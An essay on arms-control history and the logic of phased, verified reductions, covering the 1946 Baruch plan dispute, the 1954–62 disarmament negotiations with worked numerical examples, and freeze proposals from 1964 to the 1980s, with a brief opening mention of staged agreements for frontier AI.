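# Balanced phased reductions as an answer to the question of who disarms first

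## Why neither side wants to disarm first

In balanced phased reductions, rival states cut their weapons side by side in steps, each with a fixed size, a deadline and a way to check that it happened. The method addresses the old problem that two states may both prefer a world without a certain weapon and still keep their own, because whichever gives it up first is vulnerable until the other follows. In a sequencing dispute, rivals accept the same end state but disagree about the order in which to give up weapons, secrecy or control. The United States and the Soviet Union began such a dispute in 1946 and did not agree on common principles for disarmament until 1961. Later treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons contain detailed schedules for phased reductions. In 2025 and 2026 several authors proposed staged agreements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose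 AI systems at a given time.

### The dispute of 1946

In the summer of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not expect to remain the only one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's wartime science advisers, had estimated the American and British lead at three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United Nations had just created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, and President Truman sent Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States.

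On 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its know-how only after states had agreed on the control system, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violators. No great power would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

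Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union with a proposal that reversed the order. States would sign a convention outlawing the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. A committee would study how to ensure compliance. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history of the talks for the US House of Representatives, quotes one scholar's view that Soviet statements on the form of control were deliberately vague.

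A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department drew up the American order of stages, and Wu describes its members' fears. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step, the Soviets would be militarily superior. Acheson wanted to use the early stages as a test, so that if other governments showed bad faith, the process would stop with the American lead intact. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible so that Americans could see where they would stand after a double-cross.

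Baruch also estimated how quickly a country could build a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, while one that seized one of the authority's own plants might need twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Arms controllers now use the term "breakout" for a rapid or secret return to a forbidden capability before the other side can respond. If the United States had already scrapped its bombs, it would have had no comparable weapons when it faced a breakout.

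To Washington, Gromyko was asking the United States to give up its bombs in exchange for signatures on a treaty. Only the United States had bombs to destroy within his three-month deadline, and no inspectors would have been in place to look for secret programmes elsewhere, such as the crash effort Stalin had ordered in August 1945. Gromyko also wanted each state to punish violators within its own borders. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of July 1946, describes the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens reviewing earlier weapons bans that had failed.

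The Soviet case against the order of steps in Baruch's plan was about as strong. Acheson's advisers had named control over the world's raw materials as the essential first step, and as Wu notes, none of the initial steps they listed would have affected American weapons plants. They left the date for handing over the plants to later negotiation. The Soviet Union would therefore have opened its territory to foreign surveyors at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until an unspecified date. The advisers even reassured American readers that if the system broke down halfway, all the operating plants would still be in the United States. For the Soviet Union, that prospect was the reason to object. In October 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

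A better timetable probably would not have rescued these talks. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway read the cables between Molotov and Stalin and concluded that their close attention to the negotiations does not show that they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. If that is right, the 1946 dispute was only partly about the order of steps, because neither government had really accepted going without the bomb. The Commission approved a report along Baruch's lines on 31 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote useless. By September 1949 the Soviet Union had exploded its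 own nuclear device.

### Stages become common ground

The resolution that created the Commission called for its work to proceed in separate stages, each building confidence for the next. According to Wu, the Soviet government had accepted this wording in December 1945 mainly in return for a close link between the Commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto. But in 1946 stages were an American demand, and they governed how fast the United States would give up its atomic monopoly. They did not become a way of matching one side's sacrifices against the other's until eight years later.

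By then the argument covered conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons. On 11 June 1954 Britain and France submitted a memorandum to a United Nations sub-committee, where they were negotiating in private with the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, described the plan to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1954). In a preliminary phase, the international control body would take up its posts. In the next, states would make half of the agreed cuts in conventional arms and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. In the last, they would make the other half and eliminate their nuclear weapons.

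Each phase, or stage, of a reduction schedule has its own measures and deadline. A transition condition is what states must do, and inspectors must verify, before the next stage begins. In the Anglo-French scheme, the control organ itself would regulate the timing.

The Soviet delegate rejected the memorandum in June. According to Lloyd, he called detailed discussion a waste of time until the West accepted an immediate and unsupervised ban on the use of nuclear weapons. On 30 September the Soviet government accepted the memorandum as the basis for a treaty. Andrei Vyshinsky explained the change to a committee of the UN General Assembly on 25 October, the same day that Anthony Eden welcomed it in the Commons (Hansard, 1954). The Soviet government now accepted the principle of stages and wanted two, each lasting six months or a year. States would make half of the agreed conventional cuts in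 the first stage and the other half in the second, together with the complete prohibition of atomic weapons. Putting half of the conventional cuts first was a real concession, because the Soviet Union had insisted for years on banning the bomb before anything else.

Vyshinsky conceded much less on control. Under his proposal, a temporary commission would oversee the first stage without on-site inspections, and a permanent body would be set up only in the second. He asked why the cuts should wait for a complicated atomic inspectorate that would have nothing atomic to inspect yet. The Australian delegate objected that even the temporary commission would still be forming when the cuts began. Vyshinsky replied that it would be at work before the six months or a year were up. He thereby more or less conceded the point, and a commission with no right to inspect sites would have had trouble finding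 out what it had missed.

He also noted that both texts measured the cuts from forces as they stood on 31 December 1953. A baseline consists of the declared and checked holdings from which states measure their reductions, but the two sides had only a date and no declared figures. The lack of figures turned out to matter in the spring of 1955.

### Three ways of measuring a cut

In March 1955 the Western governments proposed limiting the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. The Soviet delegate wanted all five to cut their forces by a third, which the West had resisted since 1948. The British minister Anthony Nutting told the Commons that when the others asked what a one-third cut would do to Soviet forces, the delegate refused to say until they had signed the treaty (Hansard, 1955).

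The quarrel was over whether to use proportional cuts or an equal ceiling. Suppose A holds 1,000 weapons and B holds 600. A proportional cut reduces both arsenals by the same percentage, which keeps the ratio between them. An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for both sides, so A must cut more. Under a third, cruder rule, each side removes the same number of weapons.

| | A removes | B removes | A has left | B has left | A's weapons for each one of B's |
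|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | – | 1,000 | 600 | 1.67 |
| Same number: 300 each | 300 | 300 | 700 | 300 | 2.33 |
| Proportional cut: half each | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 | 1.67 |
| Equal ceiling of 400, first step | 300 | 100 | 700 | 500 | 1.40 |
| Equal ceiling of 400, second step | 300 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

Taking 300 weapons from each side is a bad deal for B, even though it sounds fair. The gap stays at 400 weapons while B's stock halves, so A goes from well ahead to having more than twice as many weapons as B. B should therefore reject this rule, though A would favour it.

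Halving both stocks leaves A with the same relative lead, which A can accept. B also benefits, since the gap in weapons shrinks from 400 to 200, but it has to sign a treaty that makes it permanently the weaker party.

B prefers the ceiling. To reach 400, A gives up 600 weapons and B only 200, and A loses its lead. A needs some other reason to agree, such as inspection rights, cuts in another weapon where B is ahead, or a suspicion that B will catch up anyway. The two steps in the table, with each side removing half of its initial excess over the ceiling in each step, make the ceiling easier for A to accept. If A moves first and goes straight to 400, it faces B's 600 until B follows. If both sides cut in steps, A's largest disadvantage is 400 against 500.

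Overstating its baseline helps a state under a percentage cut, but not under a fixed ceiling. If B claims 800 weapons when it has 600, a cut by half lets it keep 400, so it scraps 200 real weapons instead of 300. Under a ceiling of 400, B ends up with 400 whatever it claimed. Hidden weapons matter more under either rule as the cuts get deeper. If B has 100 secret weapons on top of its 600, it starts with 700 against A's 1,000, but at the ceiling it leads by 500 to 400.

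The positions of March 1955 fit this fairly well if A is the Soviet Union and the weapons are soldiers. The Soviet Union, which had the mass army, wanted a percentage cut, while its rivals wanted a ceiling. Without a baseline, nobody outside Moscow could have worked out how many soldiers a one-third Soviet cut would remove, or checked afterwards that it had happened.

### What the Soviet Union accepted in May 1955

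The two sides also disagreed about when to start eliminating nuclear weapons. Under the Anglo-French plan, this would start only after all the conventional cuts, and the Soviet delegate complained that the West was putting it off to the very end. The Soviet Union wanted it to start when half the cuts were complete. On 19 April Britain and France offered a compromise, with elimination starting after three-quarters of the cuts.

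For three weeks the Soviet delegate dismissed this. On 10 May he accepted it, along with the Western ceilings and a single control organ whose powers would grow as disarmament went on. Nutting told the Commons in June that the change was an important step forward, though he was not sure the control organ would have enough power (Hansard (1955)). The French delegate, Jules Moch, thought it all looked too good to be true.

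In *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) compared the two sides' positions point by point and found that, even after the May proposal, they still disagreed about the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The West wanted inspectors in position before each stage began and wanted the next stage to wait for their report, with only tentative deadlines. The Soviet Union wanted inspectors to arrive as each stage started and the next stage to begin on a fixed date, six to twelve months later, whatever had happened. Soviet negotiators called the Western version a leftover of the Baruch Plan, while Western negotiators called the Soviet version automatic.

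This repeated the dispute of 1946 on a smaller scale. If each stage starts on a fixed date, a state that keeps its word may enter the next stage beside one that cheated in the last. If each stage depends on a report, whoever controls the reporting body can stop the process when it suits them, and the Soviet Union had already lost to a ten-vote majority. Western governments later made that second fear more reasonable. In a United Nations record of the same sub-committee, a Western delegate says that the later cuts in manpower must wait for progress in settling major international political problems, which no inspector can certify and any government can deny.

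In its May proposal, the Soviet government also conceded that a state could make atomic and hydrogen bombs in secret, beyond the reach of any inspection, and that states did not trust one another enough to open their industries. It offered instead to station observers at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to give warning of a surprise attack. Clemens and Griffiths point out that this admission contradicted the proposal's call for complete nuclear disarmament under controls that might not be adequate.

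The bargain did not last the year. At the Geneva summit in July, the Western leaders talked about inspection and budgets but did not mention their own spring proposals. On 6 September the US delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all of his government's pre-summit disarmament positions. He and the other Western delegates called for more research into the difficulties of control that the Soviet statement of May had raised.

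## The 1961 McCloy–Zorin principles and the disarmament drafts of 1962

General disarmament talks stopped in June 1960, when the Soviet delegation walked out of a ten-nation committee. On 30 March 1961 the American and Soviet governments told the UN General Assembly that they would try to restart them. John McCloy, a lawyer and banker who advised President Kennedy on disarmament, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, met in Washington in June, in Moscow in July and in New York in September. They agreed on eight paragraphs of principles but not on which countries should join the new talks. Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, sent the principles to the General Assembly on 20 September in a signed *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961).

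The two governments named general and complete disarmament as the goal. States would keep only the non-nuclear arms they needed for internal order, and would supply troops for a UN peace force. The fourth paragraph, on stages, the fifth, on balance, and the sixth, on inspection, matter most for phased reductions.

### Three rounds of talks

At the first session, on 19 June, McCloy wanted to begin with the list of countries and Zorin with the substance. McCloy then handed over a short American draft, which the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19* reproduces. The draft already contained most of the later rules on stages. Its test of fairness was that disarmament should at no time "adversely affect the security of any State", which is slightly different from the test the two sides later agreed on.

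McCloy also wanted to be free to carry out some first measures before the whole treaty was ready. Zorin did not rule out separate measures that would reduce tension, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, but the Soviet government wanted one treaty covering everything.

On 27 July McCloy met Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who had just read Kennedy's speech on Berlin and taken it as an ultimatum. Much of the Soviet record, the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), consists of threats of war. Khrushchev then argued that each stage of disarmament should have its own inspection, matched to the cuts in that stage. If inspectors went everywhere before anyone had disarmed, he said, they would be collecting intelligence, and what they saw might give the Americans a reason to abandon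 disarmament. He renewed the Soviet offer of 1955 to admit observers at transport junctions and airfields, but would not let them near missile sites while the United States kept bases abroad. He said inspectors could go anywhere once the armies were gone, because there would be nothing left to spy on.

The Soviet side produced a new draft of the principles the same day. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American embassy in Moscow thought the draft weakened the American claim that the Soviets were blocking the talks by refusing to discuss principles. Secretary of State Dean Rusk still expected no agreement, and McCloy asked for a recess.

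By the time they met again in September, the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing and a wall divided Berlin. On 14 September Zorin still wanted a fixed final date for complete disarmament, an explicit reference to foreign bases, and a "troika" of Western, socialist and neutral states to command the international force. McCloy replied, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), that a troika would amount to a veto and that time limits should leave room to examine progress at every stage. He had also put forward a revised American text, and on 18 September Zorin accepted all but one sentence of it.

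### What paragraphs 4 and 5 require

Under paragraph 4, states disarm in an agreed sequence of stages, with a time limit for each measure and each stage. A new stage can begin only after a review of the previous one and a decision that states have carried out all its measures and that inspectors have verified them. Any additional inspection arrangements for the new stage must also be ready to operate.

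Paragraph 4 combines the deadlines that the Soviet Union had wanted in 1955 with the transition condition that the West had wanted, so each side could find its own position in it. It does not cover the case in which a deadline arrives and a state has not complied, nor does it name the body that decides.

Paragraph 5 requires balance at every stage, so that no state or group of states could "gain military advantage" at any point and security would be equal for all. If both sides finish with no weapons, they will be equal at the end, but a state that fell behind partway through could lose a war before then. The paragraph does not define military advantage or list the forces that count towards it.

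### The sentence that the United States dropped

The missing sentence belonged to paragraph 6. It would have required inspectors to check both that states made the agreed cuts and that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". The quoted wording is from the State Department's *Freedom From War*, the American disarmament programme published on 25 September 1961, which kept the requirement. Without the sentence, paragraph 6 still gives inspectors access without veto to all places "as necessary" for effective verification, but the two sides disagreed about what inspectors had to verify.

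In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean advised Kennedy to drop the sentence. They thought that refusing at this point would look like a search for a pretext, and that accepting would end what they called the Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament. They saw little danger in accepting, because Zorin had agreed to leave the question open without prejudice to either side and McCloy would restate the American position in a letter. They admitted that the agreement might appear more meaningful than it was. NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomats in New York took it for a major breakthrough. Rusk told the White House that it was neither a disarmament agreement nor a plan.

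McCloy sent his letter on 20 September, and Zorin replied the same day. The two governments were still arguing on 15 November, with Stevenson now speaking for the United States. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961), Zorin quoted McCloy's description of the dropped requirement as "a key element in the United States position". He said that inspectors should verify disarmament, not the weapons that states still held, because inspecting those weapons would amount to legalised espionage and give an advantage to any state planning an attack. Stevenson answered that watching a state destroy one weapon was pointless if it might be building two others, and that arsenals could be larger at the end of the first stage than at the beginning.

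A state might declare 400 missiles, destroy 120 of them in front of inspectors and keep 280. If it really had 500, it would keep 380, and the inspectors could count the 120 correctly without knowing about the undeclared hundred. Searching for the undeclared missiles would also show the inspectors where many of the 280 legal ones are, and the other side could use that information to attack those missiles.

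On verification alone, the American position was better. Both governments proposed ceilings on troop numbers, and inspectors cannot confirm that a state has only 1.7 million soldiers left by counting those who go home. Zorin complained that the American programme combined very small first cuts with inspection of nearly everything, but this worry was reasonable too, especially in an early stage, when most weapons are still in place. He also recalled Khrushchev's offer to accept any Western system of inspection if the West accepted the Soviet disarmament programme. The offer was less generous than it sounds, because that programme abolished the missiles first.

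### The two drafts

An enlarged committee, which included eight countries from outside the two alliances, began meeting in Geneva on 14 March 1962. The Soviet Union submitted a complete draft treaty the next day, and the United States submitted an outline on 18 April. Zorin and Dean (1962) reproduced the Soviet draft in their progress report, *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference*. Stevenson (1962) later circulated the American text to the whole United Nations as *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament*. The draft treaty and the outline both repeat the rule against military advantage almost word for word.

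Under the Soviet draft, disarmament would take four years. In a first stage of 15 months, states would destroy every means of delivering nuclear weapons: rockets, all submarines, and any aircraft, artillery and surface warships suited to the purpose. They would also close all foreign bases and bring their troops home, and the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their forces to 1.7 million. They would destroy the bombs themselves only in the second stage, when the ceiling on forces would fall to a million. Khrushchev had explained this order to McCloy by saying that bombs are easy to hide but nobody can throw them by hand, so there is no sense in keeping them without missiles and aircraft.

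The American outline was slower and cut all major arms by the same proportion. In the three-year Stage I, each of the main military powers would cut every type of weapon in ten categories by 30 per cent, in yearly steps of 10 per cent of the original stock. The categories ran from long-range bombers and missiles to tanks, artillery and warships. States had to declare each model separately, so the United States would list its B-52 bombers apart from its Atlas missiles and could not meet the quota by scrapping only its oldest equipment. Early in each step they would move the weapons due for elimination to depots under international supervision, and later in the step destroy or convert them. Stage II, also three years long, would remove half of the remainder, and the last stage would remove the rest. A state that joined only in Stage II would cut by 65 per cent at once, to match the combined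 cuts of the first two stages.

The drafts also specify how the move from one stage to the next would be decided, which paragraph 4 leaves open. Under the Soviet draft, an international disarmament organisation would review each stage and decide whether states had completed it, a change from the automatic dates of 1955. Under the American outline of April, a permanent member of the organisation's Control Council could object that Stage I was incomplete and have it extended by up to three months. If the objection stood, the question would go to the Security Council, where any great power could use its veto. Stage II also could not begin until all militarily significant states had joined, so a country such as China could have delayed the whole schedule by staying out.

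### Both plans on the same stocks

Suppose that the West has 1,000 nuclear delivery vehicles and 10,000 tanks, and the East has 400 delivery vehicles and 20,000 tanks. These figures are invented. The Soviet draft requires states to destroy the equipment of the units they disband, so suppose also that the West has 2.5 million soldiers and the East 3.4 million, with each side's tanks spread evenly among its soldiers.

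| | West: vehicles | East: vehicles | West: tanks | East: tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| US outline, after Stage I (3 years) | 700 | 280 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| US outline, after Stage II (6 years) | 350 | 140 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| Soviet draft, after first stage (15 months) | 0 | 0 | 6,800 | 10,000 |
| Soviet draft, after second stage | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | about 5,900 |

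Adding vehicles and tanks together requires an exchange rate, so let one vehicle be worth *w* tanks. Western strength at the start is then 10,000 + 1,000*w*, and Eastern strength is 20,000 + 400*w*. Stage I of the American outline multiplies every number by 0.7, which leaves the ratio between the two sums unchanged for any value of *w*. A proportional cut in every type of weapon was attractive because it let the United States call its plan balanced without agreeing with the Soviet Union on how many tanks a vehicle was worth.

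The Soviet government could call its own plan balanced in another sense. After 15 months neither side would have any means of delivering nuclear weapons or any foreign bases, and both would have the same number of soldiers. But whether the West would have gained or lost relative strength depends on how many tanks a nuclear delivery vehicle is worth. At the end of the first stage, the West would have 0.68 tanks for each Eastern one. If a vehicle is worth two tanks, Western strength was only 0.58 of Eastern strength at the start, so the West would have gained. If a vehicle is worth fifty tanks, Western strength was 1.5 times Eastern strength at the start, so the West would have lost more than half of its relative strength. At about five tanks per vehicle, its relative strength would not have changed.

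American officials had the same worry about their own programme. In *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy, August 11*, McCloy (1961) wrote that the only issue still open inside the government was a Defense Department request to link cuts in delivery vehicles to simultaneous cuts in troops and conventional arms. Vannevar Bush had raised much the same worry about the bomb in 1946.

The American outline looks much less neutral if each side's strength includes its foreign bases, which the outline does not cut. Zorin had objected in November 1961 that the American programme weakened the main Soviet means of defence in the first stage and did not touch American bases abroad. Suppose that the West has 100 foreign bases and the East 20, that a base is worth 100 tanks, and that a vehicle is worth ten tanks. The West is then 1.15 times as strong as the East at the start and 1.28 times as strong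 after Stage I. On these assumptions, Zorin was right that the plan broke the rule against military advantage.

Proportional cuts can also change the balance when absolute numbers matter. If a tenth of each side's vehicles would survive a surprise attack, the East would have 40 survivors before the cuts and the West 100. After Stage I they would have 28 and 70. If a country needs about 30 surviving vehicles to deter an attack, the cuts have removed the East's deterrent but not the West's, even though the ratio is still 2.5 to 1. A weighted sum does not capture this, because the last few missiles that make retaliation possible are worth far more than the next hundred.

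### Keeping some missiles until the end

The speed of the Soviet first stage made breakout very rewarding. If one side hid 20 missiles and the other destroyed all of its own, the cheater would have 20 missiles against none after only 15 months. Khrushchev had suggested a way to avoid this in July 1961, when he told McCloy that disarmament could begin with ground weapons instead, so that missiles could serve for some time as "a weapon of restraint".

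In September 1962 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate of 1946 and now foreign minister, proposed at the General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union each be allowed to keep a strictly limited number of intercontinental missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage. A year later he extended the period to the end of the third stage.

If each side keeps 50 missiles in the example, a cheater with 20 hidden ones has an advantage of 70 to 50, but the honest side can still retaliate, so a surprise attack is much less tempting. The offer therefore dealt with the most dangerous feature of the Soviet draft. It did little to meet the West's other objection, because to get down to 50 the West would have to destroy 950 vehicles in the first stage and the East only 350, and the West would still have to bring its troops home from Europe.

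The offer also made it harder for the Soviet side to avoid the issue raised in the dropped sentence. If a state may keep 50 missiles, inspectors must be able to tell whether it has kept 50 or 70, which they can do only by checking the retained missiles and searching for hidden ones. Because it permitted so few missiles, the offer required better inspection of what was left than the American plan did in its early years.

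### Opening the country zone by zone

Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, had devised an inspection scheme that tried to meet both sides' objections, and the American outline included a version of it. Each state would divide its territory into zones. At the start of each step, it would declare the total number of weapons in every zone, but not their exact locations. The state would have to reveal where everything in a zone was only after the other side had chosen that zone for inspection. Inspectors would then search it from the air and on the ground, while other arrangements guarded against movement in or out. Inspected zones would stay open, and by the end of the last stage the whole country would be too.

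Access grows with disarmament, much as Khrushchev had wanted, but inspectors also see what a state has retained. The scheme works because the state does not know which zone the other side will choose, so it has a reason to declare the weapons in every zone honestly. Suppose there are 20 zones, with six open after the 30 per cent cut and 13 after the 65 per cent cut, and inspectors find whatever an open zone contains. A state that hides weapons in one zone runs a 30 per cent risk of discovery by the end of Stage I and a 65 per cent risk by the end of Stage II. If it spreads them over three zones, the risks rise to about 68 and 97 per cent.

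A cheater would do best to put everything in one place, and would then probably escape detection for the first three years. That may be tolerable while the other side still has 70 per cent of its weapons. The American outline described roughly this trade-off when it said that the amount of inspection should depend on the amount of disarmament and on the danger from a violation.

The Soviet side had more to lose from inspection by zones. If a state spreads its missiles evenly, then after Stage I it keeps 70 per cent of them, and 70 per cent of those are in closed zones, so only 49 per cent of its original missiles are still hidden from the other side. After Stage II the figure is 35 per cent of 35 per cent, or about 12 per cent. The East's 400 missiles fall to 140, of which only 49 are hidden. Secrecy therefore disappears much faster than the weapons do, which is a serious problem for a country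 whose small force depends on not being found, so zones only partly met the Soviet objection to inspection.

### No treaty, and no common scale

By 1 June 1962 the Geneva committee had held 46 plenary sessions. It had provisionally accepted a draft preamble containing alternative wordings and was working on a general first part. The Soviet Union and the United States had also jointly prepared a *Working draft of Article 4 of Part II of the treaty*. In the Soviet draft, Article 4 lists the tasks of the first stage, the stage on which the two plans differed most.

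The committee never produced a treaty, and the texts explain much of the failure. The United States would not give up its delivery vehicles and overseas bases within 15 months, and the Soviet Union would not open its territory in return for a 30 per cent cut that left those bases in place. Gromyko's offer and zonal inspection each reduced one side's fears, but even if both had been accepted, the two sides would still have had to agree on the size and order of the first cuts. Smaller agreements did not require them to settle the military balance as a whole. At the General Assembly in 1963, the Soviet Union credited the improved climate to the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis and the new treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Proposals to freeze weapons at existing levels soon followed.

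The American outline allowed states to go on producing some arms during Stage I if they destroyed others in exchange. Counting weapons was not enough, because a modern missile can do far more damage than the old one it replaces. For heavier aircraft and longer-range missiles, states therefore had to compensate not only for the number of new weapons but also for their "destructive capability". The provision gives no unit for destructive capability, so two governments that had agreed on every number could still have quarrelled over whether one new missile equalled two old ones or five.

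Without an agreed measure of military strength, nobody can show that a schedule satisfies paragraph 5. Proportional cuts avoid this problem only for the listed weapons, and only as long as absolute numbers do not matter. The principle is still useful for ruling out extreme proposals such as Gromyko's of 1946, under which one side would have disarmed before any inspectors were in place. But it is not enough for choosing between two serious plans like those of 1962, and each government sincerely accused the other of violating it.

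McCloy's draft of 19 June was more workable in this respect. Each government had to judge only whether a step would harm its own security, and the two governments did not have to judge alike. Suppose that Western planners value a delivery vehicle at two tanks and Eastern planners value it at twenty. Each side would then think that the first stage of the Soviet draft improved its relative position, the West because it cuts the Eastern lead in tanks and the East because it removes the Western lead in vehicles. They could both sign under the June wording, whereas under paragraph 5 they would have to argue about which of them had gained an advantage. The weakness of the June test is that a government can always claim to feel less secure, and no inspector can prove it wrong.

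## Proposals to freeze weapons before reducing them

In a freeze, rivals keep their weapons at present levels before reducing any. A freeze is attractive because it avoids most of the questions that negotiators could not settle in 1962. Neither side has to destroy a weapon, decide how many tanks a missile is worth, or disarm first. A government can explain it to voters in one sentence, and in theory both sides can stop adding weapons on the day they sign.

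The usual objection is that a freeze preserves whatever lead exists, because the side that is behind gives up its only way of catching up. The Soviet Union raised this objection in 1964 and the United States in 1982. Pakistan has raised it since 2009, and it also comes up in debates over pausing AI development.

### Johnson's offer of 1964

On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and on the missiles meant to shoot them down. That year the United States had roughly 800 intercontinental missiles, 400 submarine missiles and 600 long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles, fewer than 200 long-range bombers and a little over 100 submarine missiles, most of them short-range.

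The freeze offer grew out of the American disarmament outline of 1962. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) acknowledged in an internal history that the outline would have preserved American nuclear superiority. The agency had wanted to offer the first 30 per cent cut in delivery vehicles separately, without conventional cuts, but could not win approval in Washington, and the freeze came out of that discussion.

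The freeze offer would have required the United States to give up little, since it might have stopped building at about the same level anyway. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, written shortly before the offer, discusses a planned force of 950 Minuteman missiles and recommends spreading production of the last 150 over an extra six months. Among the arguments against this recommendation, it lists the difficulty of selling Congress a military budget that, for the first time, included no further strategic build-up.

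American officials wanted to protect one future project, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they did not see the freeze as a great problem for the fleet, because they expected negotiations to take three or four years and the fleet might exist by then.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, attacked the plan in March. The N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* reported that he called it an excuse to build up medium-range and tactical weapons, and complained that it would not touch existing stockpiles or the Polaris missiles that Britain was getting from the United States. In July a British minister told the Commons that there had been no progress (Hansard, 1964). In August the Americans explained how they wanted to verify the freeze. They did not ask to count existing Soviet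 weapons, which had been an obstacle in earlier talks, but the Soviet side still considered the inspection excessive. At the United Nations, the Soviet Union called such proposals "control without disarmament".

According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the more basic Soviet objection was that the plan would freeze the Soviet Union into strategic inferiority. The Soviets preferred to eliminate all bombers, as Tsarapkin set out in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *ENDC/PV.199*. That proposal was no more neutral than the freeze, since the United States had about 400 more long-range bombers.

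The United States was making the same argument against a different freeze at the time. Poland had proposed freezing all nuclear charges in the two German states, Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States objected in April 1964 that this would restrict NATO's defences but not the Soviet forces just to the east that threatened Europe.

Judged by missile numbers, the Soviet Union was right to refuse Johnson's offer of a freeze. By 1972 it had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, which the freeze would have prevented. In 1965 the American disarmament agency estimated that a continued race would put the United States at a disadvantage within a few years, though the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission questioned the estimate.

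The agency also tried to add reductions to the freeze. It knew that equal percentage cuts favoured the United States, but thought them almost impossible to negotiate because the Soviet Union would have to declare its baseline and so formally admit that it was behind. It suggested instead that the United States give up about 700 aircraft and missile launchers over three years if the Soviet Union made comparable cuts, with neither side having to declare its baseline first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could fill its quota with short-range and obsolete weapons while the United States would have to scrap half its Minuteman force. Washington settled for a much vaguer offer. In a later message to the Geneva committee, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Johnson offered to explore significant reductions if the freeze made progress, but it made none.

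### The SALT I Interim Agreement

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, negotiated in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). For five years neither side would start building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. A protocol limited submarine missile launchers to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The two countries could exceed their starting levels, 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, only by retiring older launchers.

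| Holdings in 1972, partly estimated | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Long-range bombers | about 450 | about 140 |
| Strategic warheads and bombs | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

The launcher figures include launchers under construction. The Soviet government did not declare how many land-based launchers it had, so the freeze's only stated baseline was the Americans' own count. This was workable because missile silos are visible from satellites.

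The agreement fixed a Soviet lead of about 600 launchers, but it did not cover bombers or limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. By 1977 it had about 8,500 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had roughly 4,000, so the American lead in warheads had grown from about 3,200 to 4,500 during the freeze.

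The agreement's freeze on launchers mostly restrained the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union already had more of them. The United States had not increased its number of land-based launchers since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding more than 200 a year in the late 1960s. At that rate, it would have gained another thousand over the five years of the agreement.

The bargain later became worse for the United States, however. The extra Soviet launchers had seemed harmless while each carried one warhead, but Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more or heavier warheads. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to fit them with multiple warheads too, and by 1980 American analysts feared that it could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. The Senate had disliked the unequal numbers from the start and demanded equal ones in any later treaty.

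### The freeze campaign of the 1980s

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, who directed a small research institute in Massachusetts, published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear warheads, the missiles designed to carry them, and new or additional aircraft designed mainly for nuclear use. They would also stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons. Her freeze covered most of what SALT I had left out.

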